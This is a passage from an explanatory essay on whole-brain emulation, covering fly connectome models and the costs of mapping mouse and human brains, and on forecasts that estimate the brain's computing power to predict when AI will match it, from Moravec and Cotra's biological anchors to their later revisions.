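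Other scientists objected to the word "uploaded". Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that the claim wasn't credible and that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain. Andregg stood by the claim but conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica, and said that uploading comes in degrees.

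The most telling response came from Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302-neuron nervous system to a virtual fly body, used reinforcement learning to train a network that linked the two, and got the fly to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the 2024 visual model, thinks any random network connected in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its connectome did better than a random network. Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, agreed that Eon's result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

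Brunton's experiment doesn't discredit the 2024 brain model, which passed a version of the same test because shuffling its connections stopped it from working. But it does show that lifelike movement is poor evidence of a lifelike brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another example, from Turaga's own laboratory. Researchers there trained an artificial network to imitate recordings of real flies, without giving it a fly's wiring, and it can make a virtual fly walk, fly and steer by sight. At least for these abilities, it has already done more than the model that copies the brain.

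### From a fly to a mouse to a person

In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a connectome of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, including the previously missing nerve cord, in *A connectomics milestone*. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Google Research, where both work, produced it with the Janelia Research Campus over a decade. Modellers can now try to replace controllers like Eon's with the circuits that real flies use, although they will still lack many details of how those neurons behave.

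The human brain's 86 billion neurons are about 520,000 times as many. Januszewski and Jain say that modelling them "remains out of reach".

The mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is the usual intermediate target for mapping. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and having people check the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a far lower estimate because of three recent advances: a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give neurons different colours, and PATHFINDER, a Google AI program that traces neurons with fewer errors.

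| | Wellcome Trust, 2023 | Asimov Press |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mouse connectome | $7.2–21.3 billion | $100 million |
| Time needed | Up to 17 years | About 5 years |
| Cost per neuron | About $100–300 | About $1.40 |
| A human connectome at the same cost per neuron | About $9–26 trillion | About $120 billion |

The bottom row only scales up the mouse figures, which probably makes a human brain look easier to copy than it is. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's but only about 1,200 times as many neurons, so there is more tissue to photograph for each neuron.

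The $100 million estimate looks optimistic even for the mouse. According to Asimov Press, PATHFINDER allows about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue to be checked per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would take more than 7 million hours, so the estimate depends on running the process many times in parallel or making it much faster.

Past growth gives a very rough idea of when a human connectome might be finished. The largest complete map grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 166,000 in 2026, doubling about every 4.4 years. A human brain is another 19 doublings away, so at that rate its connectome would arrive around 2110. Growth has been faster recently. The same Google team helped to map 25,000 neurons in 2020, and at the pace since then, the date would be about 2068. Each of these trends rests on only two maps, and both dates are for the wiring, not for a working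 emulation.

Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which is less time than Asimov Press estimates for mapping it alone. *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* (Tangermann) quotes Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as saying that after the fly, the mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". But the fly demonstration left out learning, most of the senses and the control of the limbs. A mouse emulation would have to model all of these with about 500 times as many neurons.

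Earlier promises of this sort have failed. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later backed his idea with the Human Brain Project, which spent about €600 million between 2013 and 2023. It produced useful software and brain atlases, but no emulation.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to copying a brain. Computers are nearly powerful enough to run a simple emulation, but we don't yet have the measurements needed to build one. Asimov Press reports that in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain time. But they had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth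 of the real number. Because its connections were mostly invented, the model could not be expected to think.

### Which is likely to come first?

Supporters of brain emulation once had good reason to expect it to reach human-level intelligence before other approaches. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson forecast that emulations, which he calls ems, would arrive within about a century and transform the economy. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and a typical answer was 5–10% of the way. At that rate, going the whole way would take two to four centuries, so ems would come first.

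The forecast for ems may still be right, but the one for AI now looks wrong. It assumed that progress would continue at its old speed, but large networks trained on huge amounts of data made it faster. AI systems now do research-level mathematics and complete long tasks on computers, while the best simulation of a whole brain predicts part of how a fly eats and grooms.

Even without this progress, research toward emulation might have led to brain-inspired AI first, a possibility Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014). Emulating a brain requires detailed knowledge of its neurons and circuits, but engineers could build a brain-inspired AI from a few principles while the mapping was still under way. Convolutional networks, for example, were inspired by recordings of single cells in cats, decades before anyone could map a whole fly's brain.

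Emulation would come first only if partial knowledge of the brain were nearly useless until it was complete and every other approach stalled, and each of these is unlikely. A supporter of emulation can defend the first condition by replying that the brain's abilities may depend on many mechanisms working together, so that borrowing a few of them gains little. The fly connectomes give this reply some support, because they have not yet led to any major improvement in AI.

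AI is also speeding up emulation. The software that traced the male fly's neurons includes convolutional networks, which were inspired by research on the cat's brain. More capable AI could bring a human emulation forward by decades. Intelligent machines would then have helped people to build the emulation, which makes it even less likely that an emulation will be the first intelligent machine.

A copied brain could still come first if governments stopped AI development for a very long time while brain research continued, or if "intelligent" required abilities that other machines never acquired. Someone who agrees with Yann LeCun that a machine should match a child's physical skill can deny that today's systems qualify. But that person has no particular reason to expect a copied brain to meet that standard before an improved robot does. The virtual flies suggest the opposite, since they learned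 to walk through training.

Copying a brain is not necessary to build an intelligent machine if current AI systems count as intelligent, since they were built without copying one. Otherwise it could still be necessary, but anyone who claims so still has to name an ability that only a copied brain could have. Copying a brain could plausibly be sufficient, though nobody has demonstrated this even for a worm.

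### What people might still want emulations for

An intelligent machine doesn't have to be a copy of anyone's brain, but some purposes require a copy. A psychiatrist who wanted to try a drug on a simulated patient would need a model that responded as the patient's brain does, including its mistakes. A highly competent AI with different internal workings would be no substitute. Asimov Press expects emulations to let researchers run some experiments on a computer before trying them on living subjects, and to help explain how the firing of neurons gives rise to personality. The details matter for these uses, as they do in the structure of insulin, because the result has to match something that already exists.

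Some people hope for emulations of themselves that would outlive their bodies. Such a copy would need much more than general competence, because it would have to preserve one person's memories and character. Whether the copy would be the same person is a philosophical question that we cannot answer by mapping a brain.

Safety is another motive for copying a brain. The Asimov Press essay says its author took up emulation hoping that AI based directly on human brains would act more in line with human values, but has become less sure because other AI is advancing so fast. An emulation would also inherit human faults. A faithful copy of a selfish person would be selfish, and thousands of such copies could run at high speed.

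Emulation is limited as a way to build machines more intelligent than people. Chalmers points out that once a copy of a brain is accurate, making it more accurate won't make it more intelligent. Developers could run the copy faster, combine many copies or modify it, but to modify it usefully they would have to understand how it works, and so would need the insight into thought that Drexler had hoped to do without.

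## Can the brain's computing power tell us when machines will match it?

People who don't plan to copy the brain can still use it to predict when intelligent machines will arrive. They estimate how much computing the brain does, work out when computers of that power will be affordable, and expect intelligent machines at about that time. This only works if machines get roughly as much out of each operation as brains do, and that assumption is hard to justify if the first intelligent machines work very differently. Similarly, a fly and a rocket need very different amounts of power to produce the same force.

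### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early estimate in *Mind Children* (1988). He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well enough to program computers to do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 calculations for each detection, so matching the retina would take:

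1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise and multiplied his estimate of the retina's computing power by it, which gave 10¹³ calculations per second for the whole brain.

His method has the advantage of counting the computation a machine needs to do the retina's job, rather than what the retina's cells do, so it allows the machine to use a different mechanism. But it does this only for the retina. Multiplying by 10,000 assumes that a machine could replace the rest of the brain as efficiently, and nobody had a program that did what the rest of the brain does.

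Moravec then extended the trend in computer prices to predict that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ calculations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both arrived early. Virginia Tech built a machine that fast for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card was as fast.

People disagree about whether Moravec also expected intelligent machines by 2010. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with partly imaginary opponents, has an imaginary Moravec predict them for about that year. Readers objected that the real Moravec's 2010 was a date for hardware, and one pointed to a passage in his book that implies human-level machines by 2028. Another quoted Moravec's remark that a thousandfold error in his estimate would move the date by only 20 years. A thousandfold is about ten doublings, so he was assuming that computers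 double in power every two years. Much of the method's appeal is that steady doubling turns a huge error about the brain into a modest error in the date, though it doesn't reduce errors about software.

The hardware forecasts have sometimes been wrong too. By Yudkowsky's account, the inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. A $1,600 graphics card from late 2022 was about 240 times too slow.

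### Carlsmith's range

Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports his range as 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. One way to get a figure in the middle is to count signals at synapses:

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

Each factor in this calculation is a rough estimate. With Quanta Magazine's figure of 100 trillion connections, it gives 10¹⁴. One FLOP per spike could also be far too low. If engineers needed a network of artificial neurons to replace each biological neuron, as in the experiments on pyramidal neurons, the total could rise well above Carlsmith's range.

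The range covers a factor of 10,000, or about 27 years of progress if computing power doubles every two years. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. His figures are for performing the brain's tasks, so they don't cover emulating a particular brain.

Nvidia's H100 chip, on sale since 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Buying one does not give anyone a machine as capable as a person, because most of the work, developing the right software, remains to be done.

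### Cotra's six reference quantities

Training a network takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated how much it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her 2020 report used six quantities, now known as biological anchors. *Biological Anchors* lists their sizes and the weight she gave each one:

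| Reference quantity | Total FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's computing from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network on tasks that take minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Training it on tasks that take hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Training it on tasks that take years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Training a system with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome holds | 10³³ | 10% |
| All the computing that animals' brains did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

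The weights add up to 90%. Cotra gave the other 10% to the possibility that no amount of computing would be enough with the ideas of 2020, according to a reader's comment on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in response to Yudkowsky.

For the brain-sized network, Cotra started from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and multiplied by ten, in case engineers use computing less well than evolution did. She assumed that each weight accounts for about 10 FLOP per second, which gives 10¹⁵ weights, thousands of times as many as GPT-3 has. She then used measurements on existing networks to estimate how much training so many weights would need. Training on longer tasks takes more computation because the network has to run for longer before it gets feedback on how well it did.

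To estimate the computing done over the course of evolution, she multiplied the time that animals with neurons have existed (10¹⁶ seconds) by the number alive at any moment (10²⁰) and the computing each one does (10⁵ FLOP per second). The last figure treats the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes vastly outnumber other animals.

Turning these totals into dates requires a forecast of prices. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better methods would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. If both halve every 2.5 years, each falls by a factor of 16 in a decade, and the cost drops to about $39 trillion by 2030. The largest AI budgets also grow over time, and transformative AI becomes affordable once they cover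 the cost. Combining all six quantities, Cotra estimated a 10% chance that this would happen by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### A brain's first 30 years against GPT-4 and Grok 4

Developers have already passed the smallest of Cotra's totals, so we can see what happened. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, or roughly 10⁹. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second therefore gets through:

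10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. How these compare with a brain depends on where in Carlsmith's range the brain falls:

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
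|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | One-fifth as much | 5 times as much |

Training Grok 4 used more computing than a brain does in 30 years, even by the highest estimate in the range, yet Grok 4 could not do many things that a 30-year-old could. So matching a brain's total computing does not automatically produce its abilities. The comparison shows that 10²⁴ FLOP was too little for the methods people used, but that amount might still be enough for the best possible method.

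The two totals also measure different things. The brain's total leaves out the work that evolution had already done, and much of it is used for seeing and moving. Neurons also don't do decimal arithmetic, so the brain's total has to be converted from what they do.

The comparison even reverses once training is over. A language model does about two FLOP per weight for each token, so the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, which produces 48 tokens per second, needs about 7 × 10¹² FLOP per second. That is less than the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Nobody looking only at a brain would have predicted that networks like this one need so much computation to learn and comparatively little for each answer.

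### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to use the brain's computing power to predict when machines will match it. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that intelligent machines will arrive in the year engineers can first supply a computer with 20 watts. That would be absurd because neurons use energy to pump charged atoms through membranes, while chips use it to switch transistors. He expects brains and intelligent machines to differ just as much in how they use computation. He thinks comparing their computing power seems more sensible only because we know less about how each uses it.

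*Biological Anchors* illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. He knows that the Moon travels through space, so he measures it and predicts that people will build spaceships once they can build ships that large.

Yudkowsky argues that when intelligent machines arrive depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Available computing rises and the amount needed falls, and intelligent machines become possible when the two meet. Forecasters can graph available computing, but they can learn almost nothing about the other two quantities from the brain.

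He also gives a reason to think a machine would need fewer operations than a brain. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does at a glance takes no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A computer can do a billion steps in a row in the same time, and a fast serial machine can always imitate a slow parallel one, while the reverse is often impossible. The argument is sound, but current AI makes little use of this advantage. GPT-3 passes each token through only 96 layers, and the chips that run it are fast because they do many multiplications at once.

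AI's own history supports Yudkowsky better. When Moravec wrote his book, programmers supplied most of what an AI program knew, so he had no reason to count the computing needed for training. Even in 2007, the leading entry in a Netflix contest for predicting film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a reliable way to get better results from one larger network. Given this history, Cotra's assumption that better methods halve the computing needed every two to three years looks odd. At that rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of about 50 over 15 years, so researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the networks of 2021 with 50 times as much computing. Yudkowsky found this unbelievable.

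### A ceiling instead of a date

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that Cotra was mainly trying to estimate the latest date by which machines would match the brain. If a brute-force method would work, then by the time people can afford it, they will have used either that method or a cheaper one. The reasoning still holds if the first such machine works in a completely different way, as long as it costs less. It fails only if the brute-force method doesn't work.

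In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky guesses that enlarging the GPT design to the size of a brain would produce something like GPT-4 and then stall. His imaginary opponents object that if an estimate based on the brain's computing power is useless, he can't also call it predictably too late. He grants that there is "some justice" in this, but answers that the method provides very little information about dates and that he expects intelligent machines sooner for other reasons.

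Karnofsky also answers the point about 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and if programs had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power. He thinks computing roughly meets these conditions. This is a fair defence, but it relies on AI's own record and uses the brain only to guess how much computing human-level ability will take.

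In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky conceded to critics that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way Cotra's calculation assumes. He also conceded that computing power probably isn't the only obstacle, since suitable training tasks may be hard to create. He still put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He reasoned that by 2060 people would have enough computing power for almost anything they might need to try, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems.

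### Has computing power driven AI's progress?

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, defended focusing on computing power in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. The computing power available to AI researchers has grown by many factors of ten, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Shulman therefore attributes more of the progress to hardware than to human effort, especially since researchers discover many of their methods by experimenting on better hardware.

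Chess lets us compare the effects of hardware and software, because people can run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano reported that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used. Modern hardware cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over 1,000, so hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. Software mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could hardly reach it however much computing they had.

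Another reader, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether any amount of computing would let a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, a 1960s program that followed simple scripts, compete with GPT-3. Presumably no amount would. The best reply in the thread is that every method stops improving beyond a certain scale, but researchers have so far found a new one whenever more computing made it worthwhile. If so, computing power predicts progress well, but only as long as researchers keep finding new methods. Shulman's argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power.

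Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, argues that brains are already close to the physical limits on ordinary computing and that chips are approaching the same limits. If so, engineers can't expect hardware vastly better than neurons, and chips and brains may have to make similar compromises, which is a reason to keep comparing them. If a 20-watt brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. An H100 running at 700 watts uses about 35 times as much energy per operation, a small gap by the standards of this debate.

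Yudkowsky disagrees about the limits and estimates that the brain's computation uses about half a million times the theoretical minimum energy. Part of the dispute is whether that minimum, which applies to erasing a single bit, is relevant to a brain that also has to send signals reliably over long distances. But even if Cannell is right about energy, a limit on the energy used per operation doesn't determine how many operations intelligence requires. A slide rule and a calculator could use the same energy per step and need very different numbers of steps. Cannell himself concludes that most of the uncertainty is now about software, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that several of Cotra's reference quantities are poorly grounded.

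### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra moved her median from about 2052 to 2040 in 2022, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 review of her forecast. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson published a new version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and got 2043. Two years later John Crox checked the assumptions against data from Epoch AI. He found that Cotra and Davidson had been fairly accurate about spending and the price of computing but badly wrong about training efficiency. They expected better methods to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 3.

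Multiplying that by the growth in computing gives the growth in what forecasters call effective compute. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. GPT-3's training took about 10²³ FLOP, so reaching Cotra's middle total of 10³³ requires a ten-billion-fold increase. That would take 18 years at 3.6 times a year but just under ten at 10.7, which brings the date to about 2030. Crox reran Davidson's model with the new figures and also got 2030.

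Alexander sees this as a partial success for Cotra, because correcting a single number brings her forecast into line with what many people now expect. The error also supports Yudkowsky's complaint, since the number she got most wrong was the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could read off a graph. The corrected figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that changing some of the assumptions behind such estimates can shift them by almost a factor of ten, and that much of the progress credited to better methods may come from better data.

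Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He expected intelligent machines well before 2050, and opinion has moved in his direction. He also expected the GPT design to stall at about GPT-4's level, but later models have gone far beyond that and now do research-level mathematics. However, developers added much more reinforcement learning and let these models reason for longer before answering, so nobody has tested exactly what he described. Alexander argues that no change since 2020 has been large enough to invalidate Cotra's framework. Someone who counts learning to reason at length as a new way of using computation could reasonably disagree.

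Moravec's forecast looks better now than it did in 2010. In a passage quoted by one of Yudkowsky's readers, Moravec predicted that within half a century robots would reason far better than people but see and move only about as well. He seems to have been right about the order, since AI has reached a high level in mathematics before it can reliably tidy a kitchen. But this doesn't vindicate his retina calculation, because the computing power he thought necessary was available for more than a decade before such systems appeared, and developers used far more of it for training than he had allowed for.

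### What a radically different machine leaves standing

The brain proves that a physical system of limited size and power can be intelligent. Because this is a fact about what is possible, it holds however the first intelligent machine works. Estimates of how much computing power is needed are less certain. The claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough depends on how neural spikes are converted into arithmetic operations. Even if the claim is correct and a suitable program exists, people may not be able to find it.

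Estimates of the brain's computing power are still partly useful as a loose ceiling on what machines will need. If engineers have much more computing power than even generous estimates of the brain's total, a shortage of it becomes a less likely explanation for their failure. Even the total for evolution, which seems the safest ceiling because evolution did produce intelligence, could be too low. Any species able to make the calculation will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, even if it fails on nearly all others, so repeating the search might take many attempts. The evolutionary total of 10⁴¹ FLOP also leaves out the computing needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in.

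The brain's computing power doesn't set a minimum for what an intelligent machine would need. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person while doing a tiny fraction of the brain's computing, and a machine unlike a brain might need similarly little computing for other tasks. Forecasters therefore can't rule out that intelligent machines will arrive before computers are as powerful as brains.

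The brain's computing power cannot give us a reliable date for when machines will match it. Setting a date also requires a forecast of how quickly people will learn to use computing well, and Cotra's forecast was wrong about that. Measurements of AI systems, such as how fast their abilities grow with computing and how long a task they can finish, are better evidence about timing because they come from the machines whose arrival forecasters are trying to predict.
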